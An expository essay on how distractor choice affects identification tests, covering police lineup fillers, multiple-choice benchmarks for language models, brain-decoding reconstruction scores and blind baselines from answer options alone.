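Similar distractors require more detailed knowledge, but the most similar ones available don't necessarily make the best test. Police face a comparable choice when they pick fillers, the people shown alongside the suspect in a lineup. According to *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), as many as a third of US police departments try to find fillers who look as much like the suspect as possible. The alternative is to choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the perpetrator, such as "white male, about 20", whether or not they otherwise look like the suspect.

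Unlike most multiple-choice tests, a lineup may not include the target, because the suspect may be innocent. The witness can answer that the perpetrator isn't there. Picking a filler is a fairly harmless mistake because the police know the fillers are innocent. The important measures are how often witnesses pick the suspect when he is guilty (the hit rate) and when he is innocent (the false-alarm rate).

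Colloff and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,732 people in total. Each person watched a video of a man stealing a laptop, then saw six photographs, one of either the thief or an innocent suspect and five of fillers. The fillers came from a pool of men who fitted a basic description of the thief. Other people had rated how much each man in the pool looked like the thief, and the researchers used the man with the median rating as the innocent suspect.

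The first experiment varied how closely the fillers in a lineup resembled the suspect, who was either the thief or an innocent man. The hit rate (how often witnesses picked the thief) was about 10% higher with the least similar fillers than with the most similar ones, while the false-alarm rate (how often they picked the innocent man) hardly changed. Earlier, *Lineup fairness* (Carlson et al., 2019) similarly found that witnesses separated guilty from innocent suspects better when the fillers matched the description than when they resembled the suspect.

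Colloff and colleagues had predicted this result with a simple model. A face has 20 features, such as eye colour, and each feature has five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 of the perpetrator's settings and describes five of them to the police. A guilty suspect matches the memory on all 20. A filler matches on the five described features, because the police chose him for that, and on about three of the other 15 by luck, which makes eight. Each feature adds noise with a variance of 1, so the standard deviation for a whole face is √20, and

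d′ = (20 − 8)/√20 = 2.68.

If the police choose fillers who share seven of the guilty suspect's undescribed features instead of three, d′ falls to 1.79, and if the fillers share none, it rises to 3.35.

Dissimilar fillers don't endanger an innocent suspect, because on average they match the perpetrator as well as he does. The suspect matches the perpetrator on three of the 15 undescribed features by luck. A filler who differs from the suspect on all 15 can't match the perpetrator on those three. On each of the other 12, the filler has one of the four settings the suspect doesn't have, and one of those four is the perpetrator's, so the filler matches on an average of 12 × 1/4 = 3.

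In the second experiment, the researchers chose fillers by their similarity to the thief, even when the thief was not in the lineup. Police can't do this when their suspect is innocent, because they don't know what the perpetrator looks like. This time, dissimilar fillers raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and witnesses became worse at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones. Witnesses picked the innocent suspect more often because he looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. A lineup is also unfair if only the suspect fits the description. Researchers can check for this by asking people who never saw the crime to guess who the suspect is.

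### Shared noise

The calculation above treats the noise for each face as independent. Shen, Colloff and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups*, point out that similar faces share noise as well as evidence. If blue eyes happen to seem very familiar to the witness, every blue-eyed face in the lineup gets the same boost, and a witness who compares the faces can ignore it. With two options, and a correlation of ρ between the evidence for the target and for the distractor, accuracy is

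Φ((1 − s) d′ / √(2(1 − ρ))).

Similarity increases both s and ρ. The first lowers accuracy and the second raises it.

In the 20-feature model, similar distractors still make the choice harder, but by less than a calculation with independent noise suggests. If the distractor shares k features with the target, the gap in average evidence is 20 − k, and the noise left after the comparison is proportional to √(20 − k). The gap therefore shrinks faster than the noise as k rises, and the effective d′ is √(20 − k). This is 3.5 with eight shared features and 2.8 with twelve, compared with 2.7 and 1.8 without shared noise.

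Whether witnesses benefit from shared noise depends on how they decide. Shen and colleagues compared three rules. A witness might base the decision on how familiar the most familiar face is, how far its familiarity exceeds the lineup average, or the total familiarity of all the faces. Their results support the second rule, in which evidence from shared features cancels out. This fits the idea that only *diagnostic* features, those that differ between guilty and innocent people in the lineup, help the witness. Making the fillers more like a guilty suspect turns diagnostic features into shared ones.

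According to a rival account, fillers help mainly because some witnesses who would otherwise pick an innocent suspect pick a filler instead. Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, built a formal model of this account. The model predicted that lineups would work better than showing the witness the suspect alone, but the predicted advantage was too small to fit the data.

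### How far the lineup result goes

The strongest objection to dissimilar fillers is that an innocent suspect who happens to look like the perpetrator stands out more among them than among fillers chosen by description alone. If the suspect matches the perpetrator on nine of the 15 undescribed features, fillers who differ from the suspect on all 15 will match the perpetrator on only 1.5 of them on average. Colloff and colleagues accept this, but reply that anything that helps witnesses has the same effect, including good lighting, and nobody wants lineups held in poor light to protect rare lookalikes. This is a fair reply if lookalikes are rare, but they may not be when the police found the suspect through a camera image of the perpetrator.

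The experiments also used a single video, with one thief and one innocent suspect. The evidence that witnesses got better at separating guilty from innocent suspects is weaker than the evidence for the rise in hits. It comes from comparing hits and false alarms across confidence levels, and the difference between the most and least similar fillers had a one-tailed p-value of 0.023. Colloff and colleagues say their findings have no immediate implications for policy.

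The result does not carry over directly to tests of ability. A lineup uses the witness's memory to find out about the suspect, so anything that makes the memory easier to use helps. An examiner wants to find out about the test-taker, and an easier question isn't automatically a better one. But the way Colloff and colleagues chose their fillers is still useful. The fillers matched the suspect on the description the police already had and differed on features that only the witness's memory could supply. Similarly, a question-writer should choose distractors that match the target on whatever the test is not meant to reward.

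### Random and plausible wrong answers for language models

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested the same models on the same 500 facts with two sets of distractors. Each fact had one right answer and four wrong ones. For example, one item listed five possible places where Albert Einstein died. The random distractors were right answers to other questions of the same type. The hard distractors were similar to the right answer, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. The researchers put each option into a sentence and counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

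The experiment tested whether a model can use facts in Persian that it learned in English. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned the people, places and things in the test from a set of Persian text, then trained a small English model further on the rest. "Transfer" in the table is the share of facts the model got right in English that it also got right in Persian.

| | Random distractors | Hard distractors |
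|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 67.4% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy in Persian | 42.4% | 32.4% |
| Transfer, general facts | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| Transfer, Persian-related facts | 55.2% | 25.0% |

Persian-related facts seem to transfer better than general ones when the distractors are random, but they transfer much worse when the distractors are hard. Oji and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage to names, because a model that links Persian names with Iranian cities can often pick the right birthplace from cities around the world without knowing anything about the person. The original English model, which had no Persian training, also did better on Persian-related facts than on general ones with random distractors.

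The 25% figure is unreliable because it is based on only 24 facts. These are the Persian-related facts, out of 114, that the model got right in English with hard distractors, and it got six of them right in Persian. Getting 24 of 114 right is 21%, close to the 20% expected from random picking. With random distractors, the published percentages imply that the model got about 58 of the 114 right, or 51%. So it probably knew next to nothing about these facts beyond the region they relate to.

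Random distractors are still common when researchers convert open-ended questions to multiple choice, because they take almost no effort to make. Language models can now write more plausible ones. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, built a system called AutoConverter that generates distractors based on typical errors, reviews them and keeps the most difficult. They tested four small models on MMMU, a set of exam and textbook questions about images. Average accuracy was 46.0% with distractors from a single simple prompt, 41.8% with the original human-written ones and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. AutoConverter's distractors were not consistently harder than the human-written ones, since two of the four models scored slightly higher with them.

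The more plausible a distractor is, the more likely it is to also be a correct answer. AutoConverter includes a step that rewrites distractors that are too close to the answer. Without this step, average accuracy fell further, to 37.8%, and the system's rating of whether each question had exactly one right answer fell from 4.69 to 4.28 out of 5. Some of the extra difficulty probably came from marking right answers as wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gives "buttercream" as an example of a generated distractor that requires finer discrimination, where the answer is "frosting" and an original distractor was "paint". But buttercream is a kind of frosting, so a model that picks it may have identified the image correctly. *D-GEN* (2025), which describes another distractor generator, also reports distractors that could be correct, mainly in questions about common sense.

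Distractors also don't always need to be plausible. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) looked for an efficient way to follow a model's progress during training, and tested how well multiple-choice scores tracked scores on the original open-ended questions. One question was which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment. The correct answer was Norway. The random distractors were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", and the plausible ones were Germany, Italy and Poland. Across eight models, multiple-choice scores tracked open-ended scores about equally well with either kind of distractor. On the trivia questions, the average correlation over the course of training was 0.86 with random distractors and 0.87 with plausible ones.

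Hangya and colleagues also found that random distractors worked better for the smaller models and plausible ones slightly better for the larger. They suggest that weak models make large mistakes, which absurd options can reveal, while stronger models make small ones. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested only three smaller models, so a swap between two of them would change the ranking a lot.

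## Brain decoding: high scores without knowledge of the item

Neuroscientists use identification tests to measure how much a pattern of brain activity reveals about the picture or word that evoked it. A program called a decoder receives the activity and has to pick the right item from a set. These sets often mix very different things, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis matches, so a decoder can score well by detecting only the category. For example, it can pick the giraffe from such a set if the activity reveals only that the item was an animal.

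### Two early designs

Decoders often use data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow related to neural activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Many decoders are classifiers. A classifier trained on scans of people looking at faces and houses can tell faces from houses in new scans, but it can't tell animals from trees, as *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* points out.

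Kay and colleagues (2008) avoided this limit with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a picture. Their method has four steps.

1. A person looks at many photographs in the scanner. According to HealthDay, there were two volunteers, both co-authors of the study, and each saw 1,750 photographs.
2. For each voxel, the researchers fit a model that predicts its activity from simple visual properties, such as the size, direction and position of edges.
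3. The person looks at a new photograph. The model predicts the activity that each photograph in a candidate set would cause.
4. The decoder picks the photograph whose predicted activity is most similar to the measured activity.

The model needs only the picture to make a prediction, so researchers can add candidates that nobody has viewed in the scanner. Kay and colleagues identified new photographs from a set of 1,000. Zheng's formula for classifiers also applies to this decoder. With m options and random distractors, its accuracy is the average of u^(m−1), where u is the share of the other candidates that the target beats. With two options, this is the average of u, known as *pairwise identification*, the share of comparisons in which an output is closer to its target than to one other candidate.

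*Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar model for words. Nine people thought about 60 nouns in the scanner. The researchers counted how often each noun occurs near each of 25 chosen verbs in a very large collection of text, and fitted a model that predicts brain activity from those 25 numbers. They trained it on 58 nouns, used it to predict the activity for the other two, and checked whether the two predictions matched the right scans better than the wrong ones. They repeated this for all 1,770 pairs of nouns, where chance is 50%.

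The nouns came from 12 categories of five, so only 120 of the 1,770 pairs, or 6.8%, were from the same category. National Geographic's *Computer predicts brain activity associated with different objects* reports 62% accuracy on such pairs, for example "celery" and "corn", which is just above the cut-off for a chance finding. The model scored 70% on words from categories left out of its training. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the model could handle new categories, but only weak evidence that it could distinguish words within a category.

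### From a score to a claim about the item

Later studies went further and had programs produce a picture from brain activity. Researchers often score these reconstructions by pairwise identification too, comparing each output with its target and with another picture from the test set. A high score seems to support a strong claim, by an argument like this:

1. Pairwise identification is above chance.
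2. Only a decoder with information about the individual item could score above chance.
3. So the decoder recovers the item.

The second premise is false. Suppose a decoder can identify only categories. It can identify that someone was looking at a giraffe, but not which photograph of a giraffe it was. Suppose also that the test set is large and has k categories of equal size.

A randomly drawn distractor belongs to the target's category with probability 1/k. The decoder then has to guess and is right half the time. With probability 1 − 1/k the distractor belongs to another category, and the decoder is right with some probability q. Its overall accuracy is

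Acc = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

This formula comes from *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024). If the decoder never confuses categories, q is 1. With two categories, accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5 = 75%, even though the decoder can't distinguish pictures within a category. With ten categories, accuracy is 95%.

The formula is slightly off for small test sets, because the target can't be its own distractor. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine, give the exact version. With n items in total, n/k − 1 of the remaining n − 1 share the target's category, so the probability of a distractor from the same category is

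π = (n/k − 1)/(n − 1), and Acc = 0.5π + (1 − π)q.

With 18 images in three categories of six, the chance π that a random distractor shares the target's category is 5/17, or 29%. A decoder that always identifies the category but can't distinguish between images within it scores 85.3%. Its score is 77.3% for 12 images in two categories, and would be 96.6% for Mitchell and colleagues' 60 nouns.

We can also use the formula to find q from a score. A decoder could score 80% on the 18 images with a q of 92.5% and no information about individual images. The score is therefore not evidence that the decoder has such information, though the decoder may still have it.

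The formula assumes that the categories are the same size. If their sizes differ, two random items share a category more often, so the category decoder scores a bit lower. The categories can be based on kinds of object or any other coarse property, such as whether a picture is bright or dark.

### Longer lists make categories less useful

A category decoder loses its advantage on long lists because it has to guess among all the options from the target's category, as the listener did among Haydn and his contemporaries. If the decoder never confuses categories, its average accuracy over random draws of m options from a large pool is (k/m) × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^m), where k is the number of equally common categories. The table shows the results.

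| Categories | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 95% | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | 99% | 89% | 37% | 4% |
| Chance level | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

A high score with 1,000 random candidates, as in Kay and colleagues' design, therefore requires much more detailed information than the picture's category. But that information doesn't have to be about what the picture shows. A model based on edges can identify a photograph of a giraffe from its layout without representing that it shows a giraffe.

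### Forty kinds of photograph

Shirakawa and colleagues examined whether this problem affects real studies that used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 fMRI scans from each of eight people looking at ordinary photographs. Two well-known methods used the dataset to reconstruct pictures: StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both predict features of the picture from brain activity, then feed them to an image generator that produces realistic pictures. The features include some from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

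Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of all the photographs and found about 40 clusters by eye. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe each cluster. Most clusters contained both training and test photographs, so a decoder could do well on this test by finding the right cluster. Many test photographs also had near matches in the training set, with the same subject and a similar layout.

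They then gave the decoder a much harder test. For each test photograph, they compared the features predicted from brain activity with the true features of that photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. A prediction counted as correct only if the test photograph's features were the closest match among the 8,860. With CLIP features, accuracy was nearly 0%.

The near-zero score shows that the CLIP predictions are imprecise, but not that they contain only the category, because a decoder with some information about the individual picture would also score poorly on such a long list. A decoder that could identify only which of 40 equal clusters was right would score 40/8,860, or about 0.5%. By the signal-detection formula, a decoder with a d′ of 1, all of it from information about the individual picture, would score 0.3%, and one with a d′ of 2 would score 4%.

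Shirakawa and colleagues ran the same test with features from the middle layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, and got moderate accuracy. The scans therefore contained information about individual photographs that the CLIP predictions didn't capture.

### Leaving out a whole cluster

The next experiment tested whether the decoder worked on a kind of picture missing from its training data. The researchers removed one cluster of pictures at a time, such as skiing, trained the decoder on the rest, and predicted the features of the removed pictures. As a control, they trained on the same number of pictures without leaving out any cluster.

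They scored the predictions in two ways. In cluster identification, the decoder had to pick the right cluster out of 40 by comparing its prediction with the average features of each. Accuracy fell sharply for every cluster they left out, often to 0%. In pairwise identification, each prediction only had to be closer to its target than to another test picture, and the same predictions often scored above chance.

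The two results are compatible. Suppose the decoder's prediction for a skiing photograph lands in the cluster of surfing photographs. It fails the first test because that is the wrong cluster. But it is still closer to the skiing photograph than to most of the photographs of giraffes, trains and pizzas in the test set, so it is scored correct in most pairwise comparisons.

A score of 0% is also below the chance level of 2.5%, so the decoder wasn't simply guessing. The training data pulled its predictions towards the clusters it knew. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse* and trace it to the regression that links brain activity to features. In the usual form of linear regression, the predicted features for a new scan are

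ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the training pictures and the weights m depend on the new scan. Every prediction is thus a mixture of training pictures. If those pictures fall into a few tight clusters, the mixtures will mostly stay near them.

More variety in the training data can solve this. In simulations that always used 500,000 training examples, a decoder trained on few clusters never identified a new one, but a decoder trained on enough clusters identified new ones as accurately as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, which is encouraging because filling the whole feature space would take exponentially many examples.

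Shirakawa and colleagues also tried both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from categories absent from the training set. The outputs still looked realistic but were much less accurate, and even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic pictures of something else. The image generators caused part of this failure, which no decoder could have fixed. When the researchers gave the generators a picture's true features instead of ones predicted from brain activity, they produced pictures that had a similar subject but looked quite different from the original.

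### Picking the best of several outputs

Image generators use random noise, so the same brain scan can produce many different pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and presented the one most similar to it. Choosing that picture requires the original photograph, which a real decoder wouldn't have.

To see how much choosing the best picture could achieve alone, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, independently of the other voxels, so that the scans no longer held information about the photographs. They then generated five pictures from each shuffled scan and kept the best. Some of these convincingly resembled photographs that had no connection with the input.

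These examples show that the procedure can produce convincing pictures from nothing, but not how often it does. We can still estimate the effect on a pairwise score. Suppose five outputs contain no information about the target and vary independently, and we keep the one most similar to the target. It will match the target better than a random distractor whenever the highest of six random similarities is one of the five to the target, which happens 5/6 of the time. Choosing the best of five would therefore raise pairwise identification from 50% to 83%. The real gain would be smaller because outputs from the same scan resemble each other, but scoring a selected output as if it were the only one would still inflate the result.

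Researchers can also choose which participants' results to show. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima that reconstructed imagined pictures. That study's main figures showed reconstructions from only one of three participants. The other two participants' results were in the supplement and looked noticeably worse. Shirakawa and colleagues also ran the published code several times on the same data and couldn't consistently match the quality of the published examples. They raise the possibility that the original authors showed the best of several runs, but poor reruns alone can't establish that.

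### Scoring with the features the decoder was built on

The same reanalysis found a problem with how Koide-Majima and colleagues scored their pictures. Their program adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from brain activity, and they then used the same kinds of features to measure how similar the picture was to the target. A program can score well on such a test by matching its own predictions, whatever the picture looks like.

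To show the effect, Shirakawa and colleagues repeated the reconstruction using only the CLIP features. The resulting pictures looked very different from their targets. Pairwise identification accuracy was still about 75% when they measured similarity with CLIP features, but close to 50% when they compared the pictures pixel by pixel.

The 75% score supports the claim that some of what CLIP represents can be read from the scans. If the brain activity had given the decoder no information, the score would have been near 50% with CLIP features too. But the score overstates the evidence that the pictures look like what people imagined. Even the first claim is modest, because the test used only ten photographs. If a single property, such as whether the picture shows an animal, split them into two groups of five, a decoder that detected only that property would score 78%.

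The pixel comparison is also a harsh standard, because a perfect picture of the right object in the wrong place would score badly. A program that uses only CLIP features has little information about where things are. Its near-chance score shows that its pictures don't reproduce the layout of the targets, but they could still have the right subject.

Circular scoring also makes methods harder to compare. Koide-Majima and colleagues reported 75.6% for imagined natural photographs, against 50.4% for iCNN, an older method that theirs builds on. But they scored each method with its own weighted mix of features, so the 25-point gap may partly reflect the difference in scoring. The reanalysis compared versions of the program with and without its two main innovations, using measures that played no part in the reconstruction, and found that no version was consistently better.

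### How much evidence a correct answer provides

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes all these problems with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a convincing result if the output carries information about the target, divided by the probability of an equally convincing result if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

They illustrate this with assumed numbers. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. Now suppose the test is to identify the target among 100 candidates, and a genuine decoder is right 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time. The ratio is then 0.90/0.01, or 90.

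The second figure depends on the distractors. It assumes that the spurious decoder scores no better than chance, but a decoder that could identify only the correct category out of 40 would score 37% against 99 random distractors, reducing the ratio to 0.90/0.37, or 2.4. If all 100 candidates came from the same category, that decoder's score would drop to 1%. The ratio would be 90 again if the genuine decoder still scored 90%, but that would be difficult because the distractors would be harder for it too. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend distractors from the same category, and warn that an output can pass a two-option test on brightness or category alone.

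They also say that best-of-several selection and circular scoring make a convincing result more likely when the output has no information about the target. For circular scoring, they rely on the 2025 reanalysis, which they disclose is from their own group and still under review.

### What the criticised methods can still claim

The criticized researchers did several things right. Takagi and Nishimoto stated their selection rule in their paper. Ozcelik and VanRullen didn't pick the best outputs for Brain-Diffuser, and a later report from the same line of work showed three randomly chosen outputs out of five. Both teams released materials that made the reanalysis possible, and Shirakawa and colleagues thank them for this.

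The critics' comparison also has limits. They used one person's scans from each dataset. Their laboratory produced both iCNN, the method that did best in their tests, and Deeprecon, the dataset on which the other two methods failed. Deeprecon's training set has only 1,200 pictures, compared with 8,859 for the person they studied in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so some of the failure could be due to the smaller training set.

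A separate benchmark, NSD-Imagery, offers a check on both sides. It covers 18 items that people learned before the scan: six simple shapes, six scenes and six words for concepts. In tests with 500 human raters, the distractor was a reconstruction that the same program had made from other brain activity. Both pictures therefore looked about equally realistic, and a rater couldn't favour one because the image generator was good. The chance level was 50%. Zhang and colleagues collect the results from two reports, including one on a newer method, MIRAGE:

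| Method | Seen shapes | Seen scenes | All imagined items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| iCNN | 76% | 73% | 66% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49% | 50% | 53% |

Brain-Diffuser clearly uses information from the brain, whereas the results for Takagi and Nishimoto's method don't differ significantly from chance overall for either seen or imagined items. Brain-Diffuser beats iCNN by 15 points on scenes and 8 points on imagined items, but iCNN is 4 points ahead on seen shapes. This is roughly what we would expect if Brain-Diffuser relied heavily on familiar categories, since five of the six scenes came from the Natural Scenes Dataset and the shapes didn't. With only six items of each kind, this is weak support for the critics' explanation.

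Random-activity distractors prevent a reconstruction from winning just because it looks realistic, but it can still win by showing the right category. If the target is a giraffe and the other reconstruction shows a tennis match, a reconstruction of any giraffe can win. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a second comparison, in which the program receives brain activity from a different picture in the same category. If its score doesn't fall, it recovered only the category. They haven't yet validated this measure on independent data, and NSD-Imagery doesn't divide its six scenes into categories, so researchers would first have to group them.

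## What the answer options give away

In some tests, test-takers can pick the right answer without seeing the stimulus or the question, because the options themselves reveal it. The blind baseline is how often they succeed this way. Testers have to measure it because, unlike the chance level, it depends on how the target differs from the distractors and how good the test-takers are at spotting the difference.

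### The mock-witness test

In 1973, psychologists worked out how to measure what a police lineup gives away. Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett describe the Canadian case that prompted the work, R v. Shatford, in *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*. A single eyewitness had picked the suspect from a lineup of twelve, but she had only been able to tell the police that the perpetrator was attractive. The psychologists Doob and Kirshenbaum suspected that she had just picked the best-looking man. They asked 20 people to rate the attractiveness of each man in the lineup, and the suspect scored much higher than any of the others.

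They then gave *mock witnesses*, people who had never seen the crime, the witness's description and a photograph of the lineup. In a fair lineup, about one in twelve should pick the suspect, but 14 out of 22 did. The real witness may still have remembered the man, but her choice was poor evidence that she did, since most people could make the same choice with no memory of him.

In 1979 Wells, Leippe and Ostrom proposed expressing such results as a *functional size*, which is 1 divided by the share of mock witnesses who pick the suspect. For the Shatford lineup that is 22/14, or about 1.6. The lineup contained twelve men but protected an innocent suspect from guessing no better than a fair lineup of one or two would.

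Functional size needs a margin of error. *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias* (Tredoux, 1999) recommends calculating a confidence interval for the share of mock witnesses who pick the suspect, then dividing 1 by each end. This gives 1.2 to 2.3 for the Shatford lineup. In Tredoux's own example, 8 of 21 mock witnesses pick the suspect from a lineup of six. The functional size is 2.6, but the interval runs from 1.7 to 5.9, so the lineup might be fair.

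The measure also does not reflect how the other choices are spread. Malpass (1981), in *Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups*, compares two lineups of five in which 25 of 100 mock witnesses pick the suspect. In one, the other 75 choices are spread almost evenly over the four fillers. In the other, all 75 go to the same filler. The functional size is 4 both times, but the witnesses pick only two people in the second lineup. Malpass proposes *effective size*, which subtracts from the size of the lineup according to how far its members fall short of an equal share of the choices. It is 4.75 for the first lineup and 1.5 for the second.

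Biased lineups are common. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, analysed materials from five field studies covering 1,548 real lineups. Depending on the jurisdiction, mock witnesses picked the suspect too often in 33% to 68% of the lineups sampled. The bias also seems to affect real witnesses. Identifications of the suspect came disproportionately from biased lineups when the police showed all the photographs together, but not when they showed them one at a time, probably because a face stands out only in comparison with others.

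### Effective options in a benchmark

Malpass and colleagues compare a biased lineup to a multiple-choice question whose wrong options are obviously false. The same arithmetic applies to test questions. If a model scores 50% when it sees only the four answer options and not the question, the functional size is 1/0.5 = 2, so guessing is about as easy as it would be with two equally plausible options.

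This figure is an average over the benchmark, and different sets of questions can produce it. Every question might have two distractors that anyone can rule out. Or a third of the questions might give the answer away completely and the rest not at all, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 is also 50%. In the first case the writers have to replace distractors throughout the benchmark, while in the second they can throw out a third of the questions and keep the rest.

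In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran an early version of this test on language models. They gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model beat the majority baseline (the score for always giving the most common answer) by up to 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that the models were simply remembering the test questions.

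Those models were only prompted. A model trained on a benchmark's patterns can do much better. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The table gives its accuracy on seven benchmarks and the functional size that follows from it.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Blind accuracy after training | Functional size |
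|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 2.0 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag (endings for short descriptions) | 4 | 25% | 87% | 1.1 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 1.1 |

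MMLU-Pro used a language model to write additional distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. The extra distractors did not lower the score of a classifier trained to answer without seeing the question, possibly because it can tell which options a machine wrote. If it could spot all six additions, it would be left with the original four options, on which it scores about 39%. This comparison is rough because MMLU-Pro also leaves out questions that most models found easy.

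Two of the benchmarks in the table are attempts to repair older ones, and their results show that removing the cues one test-taker uses can leave others in place. In the original TruthfulQA, test-takers could often find the answer by looking for the odd one out among four options. The second version prevents this by having only one wrong option, but the classifier still identifies the right answer 83% of the time. GoldenSwag gives lower blind scores than HellaSwag when a model is only prompted, but higher ones after training.

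The trained scores are higher than an ordinary model would get. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without training, compared with 41% after training. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not rely on such cues, even if it could, when it also has the question.

Models that reason before answering also do well when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. From the options alone, all 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models write out their reasoning improved the score with the question shown in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but improved the options-only score in just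 15.

The most worrying results are from SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, answering without written reasoning, scored about the same whether or not they saw the questions. Their ordinary scores are so hardly evidence that they can answer graduate-level questions. Seeing the questions helped noticeably more when the models could reason in writing.

### How a test-taker finds the answer

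Some cues are in a single option. Question-writers often add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true, which makes it longer than the others. Other cues come from comparing the options. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

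A test-taker may also know enough to rule options out. An option stating that spiders eat grass, for example, is unlikely to be correct whatever the question is. The options may also reveal the question. If only one of four devices burns fuel, the question may be about combustion, and a test-taker who guesses this can then answer it.

Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC to find out how models choose answers without seeing the question. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues, as when one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed a question, its guess had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

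This is good evidence that models can reconstruct questions, but not that they do it by reasoning alone. ARC has been public since 2018, so a model may have seen an item during training and recognize it from the options. None of the guesses matched a question word for word, but a model can remember a question's gist without its wording. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers checked this in several ways, such as planting obvious cues to see whether the models mentioned them, and they treat the reasoning as soft evidence.

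### Does blind accuracy mean the test is broken?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model scores above chance from the answer options alone. Chandak and colleagues argue that any such score casts doubt on what the benchmark measures, because the model does not know what it is being asked. Balepur and colleagues reply that students with partial knowledge also make informed guesses, and that working out the hidden question and answering it takes the knowledge being tested, plus some ingenuity.

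A model that sees only the answer options may reconstruct the question and solve it. It would also solve that question if it saw it, so this ability adds nothing to its ordinary score. Shallow cues in the options do add points, but only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Accuracy on the options alone therefore doesn't show how much a score is inflated.

We can estimate the inflation under a pessimistic assumption. Suppose a model with accuracy p knows a fraction k of the answers, and on the rest does as well as a blind test-taker with accuracy b. The guessing correction, with b in place of the chance level, then gives

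k = (p − b)/(1 − b).

On MMLU, where b is 39%, a score of 90% would imply knowledge of 84% of the answers, compared with 87% if we correct only for chance. For a score of 50%, the estimate falls from 33% to 18%. The blind baseline thus has little effect on the estimate for a model near the top of a benchmark, but a large effect at low scores, where most models start on a hard new benchmark.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) separates the harmful cues from the harmless ones with a test. Three strong models are given only the options, and they choose an answer and guess the question. A language model then judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. The test flags an item as having a shortcut if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

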